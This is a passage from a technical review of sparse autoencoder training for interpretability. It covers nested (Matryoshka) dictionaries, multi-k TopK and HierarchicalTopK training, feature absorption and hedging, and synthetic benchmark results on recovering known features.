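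Nesting also seems to leave partial absorption in place. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), which compares SAEs on images, found that when parent and child were both active, a stronger child tended to go with a weaker parent. Nesting reduced complete absorption but not this "soft" form. Even a small shift of the parent's direction into the child's latent lowers an L1 penalty, while the short prefix's error rises only with the square of that shift. The shift has no such benefit when k is fixed, so the L1 penalty can't explain partial absorption in every nested SAE.

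Jin and colleagues, who propose a rival method, object that nesting harms reconstruction and that nobody has clearly explained why it should fix the problems of ordinary sparse training. Nesting does harm reconstruction, though the effect on Gemma was small. The second objection seems too strong for a single parent and child, where the arithmetic is simple, but fair for a whole dictionary, where nobody has proved which latents will end up in which group.

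Nesting also doesn't ensure that two training runs find the same features. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for latents that stay useful when the rest of the SAE starts again from scratch. They began with SAEBench's nested SAE for Gemma-2-2B and repeated these steps seven times:

1. Estimate how much each latent in the smallest prefix affects the language model's next-token loss.
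2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total effect.
3. Freeze the encoder directions of those latents, reset everything else and train again.

Only 197 of the dictionary's roughly 65,000 latents were in both of the last two selections. When Martin-Linares and Ling used 197 random directions instead, the SAE soon stopped using them during training, so the survivors were not arbitrary. The number of survivors depended on sparsity. In shorter trials, few latents carried over between rounds at k values from 20 to 80, the range people often use for SAEs, and many more did at 160 and 320.

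The procedure behind the figure of 197 considers only latents in the smallest prefix and passes their directions to the next run, so it tests whether they remain useful, not whether a fresh run would find them again. Ordinary SAEs are unstable too. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which runs with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Nesting may not make this instability worse, but Martin-Linares and Ling are right that putting general latents first doesn't solve it.

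### Adoption in public releases

The largest release to use nesting is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on December 19, 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 language models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs of up to about a million latents. As McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe, the team combined nested training with JumpReLU. Instead of a penalty proportional to L0, they used one that grows with the square of the distance from a target:

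penalty = λ (2 / L*) (L0 − L*)²

where L* is the number of active latents they wanted. A further penalty discouraged latents that fire very often, and a strong version of it eliminated all those that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

Earlier latents in these SAEs fired more often than later ones, although the order was far from strict. The team also used the nesting to build SAEs that span several layers, starting from the first latents of each single-layer SAE because those should matter most for reconstruction.

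Other researchers who use this release are also using nested SAEs. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which studies how stable sets of latents are, relies on Gemma Scope 2 for most of its results. Nested SAEs are also used in vision. *CFM* (2026) trains a nested BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 latents on the outputs of an image model to describe parts of a picture using named concepts.

But nesting has not become standard. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope on April 30, 2026, according to AI Beat (2026). For one of its models, Qwen lists TopK SAEs on all 48 layers, each with 131,072 latents and k = 100. They appear not to be nested.

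Google's adoption of nested training is also limited evidence that it works. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemma Scope* page that nested training helps SAEs "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws". But the technical paper reports no comparison between SAEs trained with and without it, and lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

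## Training with several values of k at once, 2024 to 2025

The other method called Matryoshka training keeps the whole dictionary available and trains the SAE to reconstruct each input at several values of k. It began as a fix for TopK SAEs, which work badly at a k much larger than the one they were trained with.

### Testing a TopK SAE at another k

Someone who has trained an SAE with k = 32 may later want a more detailed reconstruction with 128 latents, or a shorter description with 8. Gao and colleagues tested whether one SAE could work at different values of k. They trained TopK SAEs, changed k without further training, and measured the reconstruction error again.

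When k was below its training value, each additional latent reduced the error. Raising k above its training value helped slightly at first, as Makhzani and Frey had also seen in 2013, but raising it further made the error substantially worse. The damage to the language model's predictions was milder. Gao and colleagues interpreted this as a kind of overfitting to k.

Using more latents than an SAE was trained with can increase its error. Suppose an SAE trained with k = 2 has four latents with perpendicular directions, whose pre-activations on some input are 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.3. The correct values are 2.1, 1.4, 0.4 and 0. At k = 2, the SAE leaves out the third latent, so the squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. At k = 4, the third latent is too large by 0.5 and the fourth by 0.3, so the error rises to 0.5² + 0.3², or 0.34.

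Adding a latent at size z when the right size is a changes the squared error from a² to (a − z)², which is an improvement only if z is less than 2a. Latents that TopK rejects get no gradient on that input, so training at k = 2 does nothing to keep their z below 2a there. Latents just below the cutoff are probably about the right size because TopK often selects them on similar inputs. This would explain the slight improvement at first. Further down the ranking, more of each pre-activation is likely to be interference.

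L1 SAEs don't have this problem. They are trained to reconstruct the input from every positive activation, so the error keeps falling until all the positive ones are in use.

### Adding a second k to the loss

Gao and colleagues' solution, which they called Multi-TopK, was to add up the errors at more than one k. If L(k) is the squared error with the k largest latents, one version of the loss is

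loss = L(k) + L(4k)/8

With k = 32, each training step reconstructs the input once from the 32 largest latents and once from the 128 largest. The top 32 affect both reconstruction errors, while the next 96 affect only the second. That error has an eighth of the weight in the loss, which is enough to give those 96 latents a gradient. In the example above, training would now push the third latent from 0.9 toward 0.4 and the fourth toward zero.

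Training with two values of k was enough to remove the problem at every k that Gao and colleagues tested, but it gave a slightly higher error at the original k than ordinary TopK.

Training with several values of k makes some error hard to avoid, because the best size for a latent depends on which others are active. In the pentagon example, suppose features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1 and latent 1 ranks first. When both latents are active, each should be 1. When only latent 1 is active, its best size is 1.31, because its direction also covers part of feature 2. If the loss weights k = 1 and k = 2 equally, the best compromise is 1.16 for latent 1 and 0.95 for latent 2. Compared with setting both to 1, this lowers the error at k = 1 from 1.00 to 0.93 but raises the error at k = 2 from zero to 0.024. Multi-k training therefore makes activation sizes slightly wrong again, though it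 doesn't push them all down as the L1 penalty does.

Multi-k training also makes it easier to let the number of active latents vary between inputs. Gao and colleagues replaced the selection rule in trained TopK SAEs with a fixed threshold, as BatchTopK later did. The threshold worked as well as a fixed k below the training L0 but did worse above it. After multi-k training, the two rules gave nearly the same error at every L0.

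### A Matryoshka SAE for CLIP

Zaigrajew (2025) turned the idea into a standalone method and applied it to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space so that matching pairs lie close together. The paper appeared in February 2025, after the posts that introduced nested dictionaries and before the joint paper on them, and it also uses the name Matryoshka SAE. It presents the method as a way to address both the shrinkage caused by L1 and TopK's fixed limit on how many features each input can activate.

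The loss is a weighted sum of reconstruction errors:

loss = α₁ L(k₁) + α₂ L(k₂) + … + αₙ L(kₙ)

The values of k double from 64 to 4,096, and the last value equals the number of latents in the dictionary. For the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, which represents an image with 768 numbers, an SAE eight times as wide has 6,144 latents, so there are eight values of k: 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 6,144.

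The team tried two sets of weights. Uniform weighting gives every error a weight of 1. Reverse weighting counts down from 8 for k = 64 to 1 for k = 6,144, which emphasizes sparse reconstructions. The error at k = 64 gets 12.5% of the total weight under uniform weighting and 22% under reverse weighting.

Setting k = 6,144 puts no limit on the number of active latents, so every latent with a positive value contributes to that reconstruction and gets a gradient. No latent can die merely because others always have larger values, though it can still die if its value is negative on every input.

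After training, Zaigrajew's team removed the TopK rule and kept only ReLU, so the number of active latents can vary freely between images. But as with an L1 penalty, nobody sets L0 directly. It results from training, and the weights influence it only indirectly.

The credit for avoiding shrinkage belongs to TopK, which already did so at a single k.

### How sparse were the CLIP SAEs?

The main result is an FVU below 0.1 at a sparsity of roughly 80%. This sparsity is the paper's L0, the share of latents that are zero, so a higher value means a sparser SAE, the opposite of the usual convention. The table below converts the shares reported on ImageNet into numbers of active latents for SAEs with 6,144 latents.

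| SAE | Zeros if the training k applied | Zeros reported | Active latents per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 64 | 99.0% | 95.0% | about 310 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 95.8% | 90.0% | about 610 |
| Matryoshka | no single k | 82.9% | about 1,050 |

The Matryoshka SAE describes a list of 768 numbers with about 1,050 active latents. Low error is easy to achieve in this range. For example, a dictionary could have two latents for each of the 768 numbers, one that fires when the number is positive and one that fires when it is negative. At most one of each pair is active, so no more than 768 latents fire and the reconstruction is perfect. If the remaining 4,608 latents never fire, at least 87.5% of the latent values are zero. This dictionary is sparser than the Matryoshka SAE and has no error, yet it only copies its input. The count of dead latents would reveal this, but error and sparsity would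 not.

Zaigrajew's team used the Matryoshka SAE to extract more than 120 named concepts from CLIP, then used those concepts to search for similar images and to look for bias in a classifier of celebrity photographs. The SAE therefore does more than copy its input. Its position on the plot of error against sparsity is very little guide to how good its latents are.

There is also direct evidence that this many active latents can be harmful. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions too, and Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on it with k as high as 512. Increasing k at first made the best single latent better at a classification task. It also concentrated each latent's effect on the model's output, so that removing the latent changed fewer predicted tokens. At k = 512, both trends reversed, and many latents fired on a large share of inputs. Gao and colleagues warned that reconstruction becomes trivial as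 k approaches the number of dimensions, and they fitted their scaling formula only to small k.

Four of the eight values of k in the CLIP loss are above 768. They carry half the total weight under uniform weighting and 28% under reverse weighting. For an image with 1,050 positive latents, the three largest values of k give the same reconstruction because each includes every positive latent.

The TopK rows in the table show fewer zeros than k implies because the team removed the limit from the TopK SAEs as well and tested them with ReLU alone. An SAE that keeps 64 of 6,144 latents should have 99.0% zeros, but the reported figure is 95.0%. The SAE trained with k = 64 therefore ran with nearly five times as many active latents as in training, and the one trained with k = 256 ran with more than twice as many.

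The comparison has a serious problem because the TopK SAEs were run without their limit on active latents. Gao and colleagues had found eight months earlier that a TopK SAE's error gets worse when the number of active latents rises well beyond the training k. The Matryoshka SAE, however, had trained on reconstructions with no limit. The results support multi-k training for someone who wants to run an SAE without a limit, but they can't show that it beats TopK at the k the TopK SAE was trained with. A fair test would apply that limit to both SAEs.

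The comparison also lacked the most relevant alternatives, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Both avoid shrinkage and let the number of active latents vary, which the team claims their own method does too. The baselines were ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK and BatchTopK. The team tried JumpReLU but could not get it to work and suspected an error in their code. They cited Gated SAEs but did not train any.

### Every k up to 128

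A fairer comparison came in May 2025. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, proposed HierarchicalTopK, which averages the error over every k from 1 to a maximum K:

loss = (L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K)) / K

The strongest latent on an input contributes to all K reconstructions, the second strongest to all but one, and so on. With K = 128, the latent ranked 64th affects 65 of the 128 errors, and the latent ranked 128th affects only one.

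Producing 128 reconstructions takes little extra computation because each one extends the previous one, as in a nested SAE. With optimized code, a training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for an ordinary TopK SAE, and used the same amount of memory. Including only k = 1 and every eighth value in the loss gave results indistinguishable from including all 128. Including only 1, 64 and 128 clearly increased the error below k = 128, though it reduced the error above that.

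Balagansky and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the output of the 12th layer of Gemma-2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text. They compared one HierarchicalTopK SAE with K = 128 to separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at k = 32, 64 and 128, and to JumpReLU SAEs trained with several penalty strengths. At every sparsity level from 32 to 128 active latents, the single SAE explained at least as much of the variance as the best of the others. Unlike in the CLIP experiments, these SAEs had far fewer active latents than the model's 2,304 dimensions, and the TopK SAEs were tested at the k they were trained with.

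This result is slightly better than Gao and colleagues' results suggested, since their multi-k SAEs did a little worse than TopK at the original k. The two losses use different values of k and different weights. Balagansky and colleagues also list a single learning rate for all their SAEs, so some of the competing SAEs might have done better with more tuning. A small gain or loss at any particular k probably isn't meaningful. The more useful finding is that one SAE can replace several with little or no loss of accuracy.

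The advantage disappeared above 128 latents. BatchTopK SAEs kept improving between 128 and 512, probably because they had been trained on inputs with more active latents than average.

The team also looked at why ordinary SAEs do worse when k is lower than in training. They counted latents that fired less than once in 100,000 tokens, which they called almost dead. At 128 active latents, the TopK, BatchTopK and HierarchicalTopK SAEs had similar numbers of these. When the team lowered k to 64 and 32, many more latents became almost dead in the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 128 than in the HierarchicalTopK SAE. In an ordinary SAE, many latents evidently appear only low in the ranking, so they stop firing when k is smaller. HierarchicalTopK training favors latents that are useful near the top, because those positions count toward the error at more values of k.

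A fixed threshold gave almost the same results as a fixed k, as it had for Multi-TopK. In a test with 64 active latents on average, switching to a threshold lowered the variance explained by the TopK SAE from 85.8% to 85.1% and hardly changed it for the HierarchicalTopK SAE. The TopK SAE lost little in this test because the average number of active latents stayed at its training value.

On SAEBench's automatic interpretability test, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower when trained at k = 128 than at k = 32, while the HierarchicalTopK SAE scored almost the same at both. Balagansky and colleagues suggest this may be because its latents tend to fire more strongly. They also found that its latents fire less often. They acknowledge that they tested only one language model and had no human ratings. They published the work in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

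### Does it help with absorption?

Neither the CLIP paper nor the HierarchicalTopK paper measured absorption, though the CLIP paper mentions it. For HierarchicalTopK the omission is a pity, because the team was already using SAEBench, which includes an absorption test. Their SAEs also had the same width and were trained on activations from the same language model as the ones in which Bussmann and colleagues measured a large drop in absorption from nested dictionaries.

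There is little reason to expect a similar drop. Suppose again that a child feature C occurs only with a parent feature P, and that an SAE is trained at k = 1 and k = 2. The input P + C contains both features at strength 1.

| Representation of P + C | Squared error at k = 1 | Squared error at k = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for P and one for C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One merged latent for P + C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

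With k = 2, both solutions reconstruct this input perfectly, so ordinary TopK training favors neither. Adding k = 1 favors the merged latent because it can describe the input on its own. A nested dictionary discourages merging by leaving the child's latent out of the short prefix. Multi-k training instead keeps every latent available at every k, so the SAE can always use a merged latent when that gives a shorter description.

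Whether this makes absorption worse in practice depends on the comparison. HierarchicalTopK with K = 128 should be under more pressure to merge features than a TopK SAE trained only at 128, because most of its errors come from smaller values of k. It may be under less pressure than one trained only at 32, since its larger reconstructions have room for separate latents. The CLIP SAE never trains below k = 64, so the pressure applies only on images with more than 64 features. The arithmetic also covers only strictly hierarchical features. In the toy experiment, adding a loss at a high L0 to one at a low L0 did recover the true features, so multi-k training may help when features are merely correlated and the larger k is high enough.

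The word "hierarchical" may be misleading here. The first latents in a nested dictionary are the same for every input, so they have to be broadly useful, whereas the first latents in a multi-k SAE are the ones with the highest activation on a particular input. A specific feature can be stronger than a general one, so the result is not necessarily the coarse-to-fine hierarchy that Zaigrajew describes. For a photograph of a Border Collie, the first latent could easily be one for the breed, with "dog" and "animal" further down or absent.

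The method also does not show which k is right. It saves researchers from training a new SAE for each value they want to try, but changing k after training only changes which of the learned latents are used. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of mixed features in BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b whenever L0 was below about 200, and every reconstruction in the HierarchicalTopK loss uses at most 128 latents. If their estimate also applies to this SAE, it has mixed features at all of its settings.

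The evidence therefore indicates that multi-k training fixes TopK's dependence on a single k and, when combined with a threshold, lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. There is no evidence so far that it fixes splitting, absorption or composition.

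## Mixed features in nested dictionaries, 2025

The short prefixes that protect a nested SAE from absorption have no latents for most features. If a missing feature tends to occur with one that has a latent, training mixes some of the missing feature into that latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) called this fault hedging and argued that nested SAEs are especially prone to it.

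### One latent for two features

Suppose an SAE has a single latent, and the data contain a parent feature and a child feature with perpendicular directions of length 1. The parent occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with the child in another 10%. The other 60% contain neither. Someone interpreting the latent would want it to point exactly along the parent.

Let the encoder and decoder share one direction, at an angle θ from the parent toward the child. The latent then reconstructs the part of each input that lies along this direction. The squared error is sin²θ when the parent is alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both features are present, so the average is

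error = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

Setting the slope to zero gives tan 2θ = 2/3, or an angle of about 17 degrees.

| Latent's direction | Error, parent alone | Error, both present | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly along the parent | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 17 degrees toward the child | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |
| Halfway between them | 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 |

The lean slightly increases the error on the common input but greatly reduces it on the rarer one, which lowers the average error by 30%. If the parent occurs alone with probability p and with the child with probability q, the best angle θ satisfies tan 2θ = 2q/p. This angle is zero only if the child never occurs. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the child is usually present, the lean grows to 40 degrees.

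An earlier post by the same researchers, also called *Feature Hedging*, gives an equivalent formula, which closely matches their training results. In one experiment, the parent occurred in 25% of inputs and the child in 20% of those. For these frequencies, the formula predicts that the latent's child component will be 0.24 times as large as its parent component. In the trained latent, it was about a quarter as large in both the encoder and the decoder.

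### When a stronger L1 penalty helps

An L1 penalty doesn't fix the lean in this example. The child never occurs without the parent, so a latent that leans toward the child fires on the same inputs as one that doesn't. The average activation rises only from 0.40 to 0.41. At any λ below 2, a small lean still lowers the total loss. At λ = 2, soft thresholding would subtract 1 from every activation, and a latent pointing along the parent would never fire.

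The penalty can help when the second feature also occurs on its own. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data where the second feature appeared in 20% of the inputs that contained the first and 10% of those that didn't. A latent that leans toward the second feature activates weakly when that feature occurs alone, and the penalty discourages these extra activations. With λ = 0.001 the latent leaned toward the second feature, but with λ = 0.1 it pointed exactly along the first.

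With the two rates swapped, so that each feature made the other less likely, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature. This is probably because the SAE's baseline adds an average amount of that feature, and the latent removes some of it when the first feature is present. A stronger penalty didn't help, since a negative component never makes a latent fire more often.

When the two features were independent, the latent learned only the first one. The baseline still learned the second feature's direction at a strength of 0.2, equal to the fraction of the time that feature occurred. With a second latent, the SAE learned both features correctly in the two correlated cases, so the mixing came from having too few latents.

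### Hedging and absorption

If the hierarchy is strict, however, adding a second latent makes absorption possible. The same parent and child features can therefore cause either fault, depending on the dictionary's width.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Pressure to activate fewer latents | Reconstruction error, when a feature has no latent |
| Features with their own latents | Both | Only one |
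| Relationship required | One feature occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Effect on the parent's latent | The encoder gains a negative child component, and the decoder stays the same | Encoder and decoder both gain a positive child component |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

Researchers therefore can't avoid both faults through the choice of width alone. A narrower SAE has less absorption because many child features have no latents of their own, but the remaining latents mix in those missing features.

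The two causes in the table overlap somewhat. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that hedging and splitting can both appear in a narrow SAE, and that both reduce error when width and the number of active latents are limited. This fits the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting L0 too low also mixes correlated features.

Mencattini and colleagues also argue that hedging depends on how often features occur together, not on their correlation. In their example with three features and two latents, replacing a latent for feature B with one for A and B together lowers the error if B occurs more often with A than without it. This can be true even when A and B are independent, if A is common enough. They also give an example in which features are strongly correlated but hedging doesn't occur.

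But their model has no baseline, which in a trained SAE can supply the average amount of a common feature. It also requires a latent to include all of a feature or none of it. In the one-latent example above, that would leave only the first and third rows of the table, and the model would predict no hedging, even though the 17-degree lean does better than either. Correlation therefore still looks like the better guide for an ordinary SAE with a baseline, at least when the mixing is slight.

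Whether mixing is a mistake also depends on what the SAE is supposed to recover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a language model may itself represent features that usually occur together as a single direction. A latent that reproduces that direction would describe the model correctly, even if it didn't match any concept a person would list. This question doesn't arise in a toy model, where the researcher chooses the true features.

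### Why nesting makes hedging worse

A nested SAE contains narrow dictionaries, so the latents in a short prefix can lower that prefix's error by mixing in features that only later latents represent. An ordinary SAE of the same full width has latents for these features, so mixing them does not lower its error in the same way.

The *Feature Hedging* post shows this mixing on the kind of artificial feature tree that Bussmann and colleagues had used to introduce nesting. The data had 20 features, including three parents with three children each, and the nested SAE had prefixes of 3, 12 and 20 latents. The first three latents each learned one parent, but also parts of that parent's children. The full dictionary had a latent for every feature, so the short prefix caused the mixing.

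Nesting may also make it harder to keep specific features. In the fruit example from HiPACE, three children each have a part of their own with length 0.5. An ordinary SAE with an L0 penalty keeps its child latents as long as λ is below 0.375. If nesting has already given the parent its own latent, each child latent adds only the child's own part, which reduces the squared error by 0.25. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate that the child latents stop being worthwhile at λ = 0.25, assuming that the first latent lines up with the parent.

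### Measuring hedging on Gemma-2-2B

To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added latents to a trained SAE. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, and a new latent then learns that feature, the old one should give up its share. They measured this as follows:

1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens.
2. Make a copy with 64 extra latents, and train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens.
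3. For each original latent, subtract its decoder direction in the unextended version from its direction in the extended one.
4. Measure how much of this change lies in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions, and subtract the amount that lies in a space spanned by 64 random directions.
5. Average the result over all the original latents.

They called this average the hedging degree. A value above zero means the old latents changed along the new directions more than chance would explain. They used the decoder because absorption changes a parent's encoder but should leave its decoder unchanged.

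The tests on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B covered SAEs with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree fell as the dictionaries grew and was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, but it never reached zero. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs. This fits the toy result that an L1 penalty, which BatchTopK lacks, can suppress mixing between positively correlated features. The standard settings gave the L1 SAEs an L0 of about 50 and the BatchTopK SAEs an L0 of 25, but varying L0 from about 5 to 200 had a small effect compared with changing the width.

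The decline with width is hard to interpret, partly because adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. The test also detects only the mixing that the added latents undo, so the latents of a wide SAE with a low hedging degree could still contain small amounts of many other missing features. The hedging degree also rises with the number of latents added, until that number reaches about 250.

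In a smaller test, the *Feature Hedging* post started with an L1 SAE of 64 latents on the same layer and added 64 at a time until it had 512. Between 40% and 50% of the change in the existing latents lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size.

The team also added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent learned to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. Hedging predicts this, because "rel" can also link other kinds of files and the SAE previously had no separate latent for stylesheets.

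All these measurements are on ordinary SAEs. Chanin and colleagues did not report a hedging degree for nested ones, so the claim that nested SAEs hedge more on language models is inferred from the toy results and the behavior of narrow dictionaries. The inference is reasonable, but a prefix isn't quite the same as a separate narrow SAE, because the larger prefixes also help train its latents.

### Changing the error

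The researchers first tried to remove hedging by changing how training measures error. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones, which is why the lean lowers the loss. If training minimized the unsquared length of the error instead, the exact parent direction would have an average error of 0.10 in the one-latent example, compared with 0.15 for the 17-degree lean.

Training on the unsquared length of the error from the start can get stuck in poor solutions, so the post proposed "snap loss", which starts with the squared error and switches to the unsquared length partway through training. Snap loss removed hedging in the simplest toy models, but it failed when the correlated features became more common or when the parent never occurred without at least one child.

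On Gemma-2-2B, five training runs of each kind showed no clear benefit from the snap loss. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a public release covering every layer of three Gemma models, includes snap-loss versions for one of them and also reports little practical difference.

### Balancing one fault against the other

The paper's remedy uses the fact that hedging and absorption push the parent's encoder in opposite directions. Hedging adds some of the child to it, while absorption subtracts some. If the two pressures are equally strong, they should roughly cancel. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each prefix's error a weight β:

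loss = Σ βₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the prefix sizes m

For an L1 SAE, the weight also multiplies the prefix's penalty. Setting every weight to 1 gives an ordinary nested SAE, while giving only the full dictionary a nonzero weight produces an SAE without nesting. Values in between reduce the pressure to hedge while keeping some protection against absorption.

In the earlier parent and child example with λ = 0.4, absorption returns when the short prefix's weight falls below about 0.3. Silencing the parent raised the short prefix's loss by 0.64 and lowered the full dictionary's by 0.19, so above that weight, keeping the parent active gives a lower weighted loss.

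The team tested this on a parent feature with three child features, each present in 15% of the parent's occurrences. The nested SAE had four latents, one of them in its short prefix. A large weight β caused hedging and β = 0 caused absorption, but at β = 0.25 the latents matched the true features almost perfectly. Because the team started training from the correct solution, the experiment shows only that the balanced loss barely changes that solution. It doesn't test whether training would find it from a random start.

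The same reasoning explains why letting the larger prefixes train the early latents can be better. Blocking their influence to prevent absorption has the same effect as an infinitely large β and leaves nothing to counteract hedging. This is probably why Bussmann and colleagues got worse text classification results when they blocked it. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* gives the balance between absorption and hedging as its reason for not blocking it, even though its shortest prefix has only 128 latents.

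For the language-model test, Chanin and colleagues trained nested BatchTopK SAEs with k = 40 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The prefixes had 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. They gave the full dictionary a weight of 1 and applied a fixed multiplier at each step down to a smaller prefix. With a multiplier of 0.75, for example, the weights run from 1 down to 0.32. They trained ten SAEs with different random seeds at each multiplier.

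A multiplier of about 0.75 scored better than both an ordinary SAE and an unweighted nested one on three SAEBench measures: sparse probing with a single latent, feature splitting on first letters, and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). The absorption rate also stayed low. But scores on spurious correlation removal (SCR), which like TPP works by deleting a concept's latents, were better at higher multipliers. The team expected SCR and TPP to agree and couldn't fully explain why they didn't.

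Chanin later audited both tests and found them unreliable, which makes the disagreement less puzzling. It also means TPP can't be used as evidence for the 0.75 multiplier, so the remaining evidence is sparse probing and feature splitting. In the same audit, when the nested SAEs were similar, the version that scored best on single-latent sparse probing was different for each of three seeds. The weighting result is more reliable because it used ten seeds per setting, but small differences between neighboring multipliers could still be noise.

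### Why one weight isn't enough

The first toy model was unusually easy to balance because its three child features were equally common. Chanin and colleagues then made the children appear in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences. The best weight they found by hand was about 0.17, and it still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

The one-latent formula suggests why. Considered separately, the three children would tilt the parent's latent by about 1, 13 and 32 degrees, so the pressure to hedge depends heavily on how common the child is. The saving from absorption on any one input is the same however common the child is, because silencing the parent removes the same activation. A weight that balances the two pressures for the middle child therefore leaves too much absorption for the rare child and too much hedging for the common one.

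Real features vary far more in frequency than these three, and each prefix contains many parents. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate balance for each latent, or for each later latent's effect on each earlier one, but they leave this to future work.

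## Tests against known features, 2026

Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they can't directly check whether training has balanced hedging against absorption, or whether one SAE design finds better latents than another. They rely on indirect scores, which often rank SAEs differently. With artificial activations, they choose the features themselves, so they can compare each latent with the feature it is supposed to represent.

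Many toy experiments of this kind use only a few features, and each team builds its own data, which makes the results hard to compare. In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published SynthSAEBench, a much larger test that anyone can reuse.

### 16,384 features in 768 dimensions

Each feature in SynthSAEBench is a direction in a 768-dimensional space. The directions start out random, and a short optimization then reduces their overlap. A feature and its closest neighbor still have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 on average. The researchers estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

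The program makes one activation in four steps:

1. Decide which features fire. The most common fires on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%, with weak random correlations between features.
2. Give each firing feature a strength, on average between 4 and 5.
3. Switch off every feature whose parent is absent, and all but one of any siblings that fire together.
4. Multiply each remaining feature's direction by its strength and add up the results.

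About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children. An average input contains 34 features.

The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs: L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, a nested SAE that uses BatchTopK, and matching pursuit, which chooses its latents one at a time. They trained each design at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each value.

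They scored the dictionaries by direction match. This score pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then takes the average:

direction match = (1/4,096) Σ |dⱼ · fᵢ|, summed over the pairs

Here dⱼ is a latent's decoder direction and fᵢ is the direction of the feature paired with it. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and a random one would probably score a little over 0.1, because latents can be paired with features that happen to lie nearby.

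A separate score tests whether latents fire at the right time. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which that feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The score combines them and averages the result over all latents:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

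For example, a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.98 give an F1 of 0.88. Both scores are needed because a parent's latent can have a perfect decoder direction and still miss every input on which a child has absorbed it.

### Better latents, worse reconstruction

Nested SAEs had the best direction match and the best F1, but explained relatively little of the variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but scored poorly on direction match and F1. This pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper, and L1 SAEs did poorly on every measure in those deeper trees.

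Nested SAEs compared less favorably with the other designs at low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to dead latents rather than the nested loss itself. They gave each prefix its own auxiliary loss, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The other designs had far fewer dead latents at the same L0, so for now this is a drawback of nesting.

No design came close to recovering everything. The best nested SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A probe reads a single direction, as a latent's encoder does, so a linear encoder could have used the same information. The comparison slightly favors the probes, because each had a threshold tuned to maximize its F1, while a latent counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero. Some of the gap may come from weak activations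 that a threshold would remove.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training, not the assumption that features are directions. Their data shows that SAEs would struggle even if that assumption were true, but can't establish that it is true of language models. If it is false there, that could be a second problem.

### A good result for L1

In the standard data, a feature has roughly the same strength each time it fires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried much wider spreads in strength, with standard deviations up to 10, at an L0 of 25. Direction match improved for every design, and F1 fell. This makes sense because very strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while very weak ones are hard to tell from interference. To their surprise, L1 SAEs had the best direction match at the widest spreads.

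They don't know why. Increasing the spread of strengths also leaves fewer features in the inputs, because the program sets negative strengths to zero. At a standard deviation of 10, this removes about a third of all firings.

L1 also learned better directions than TopK in several of the tests by Choi and colleagues, where feature strengths varied by only about a quarter. A wide spread in strength therefore can't be the only condition that favors L1. In those tests, the L1 SAEs had more active latents than the TopK ones, but in SynthSAEBench every design had the same L0. Together, the two results make it hard to argue that an L1 penalty always harms the dictionary. Its best-established fault is shrinking activations, which direction match doesn't measure.

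### Choosing latents one at a time

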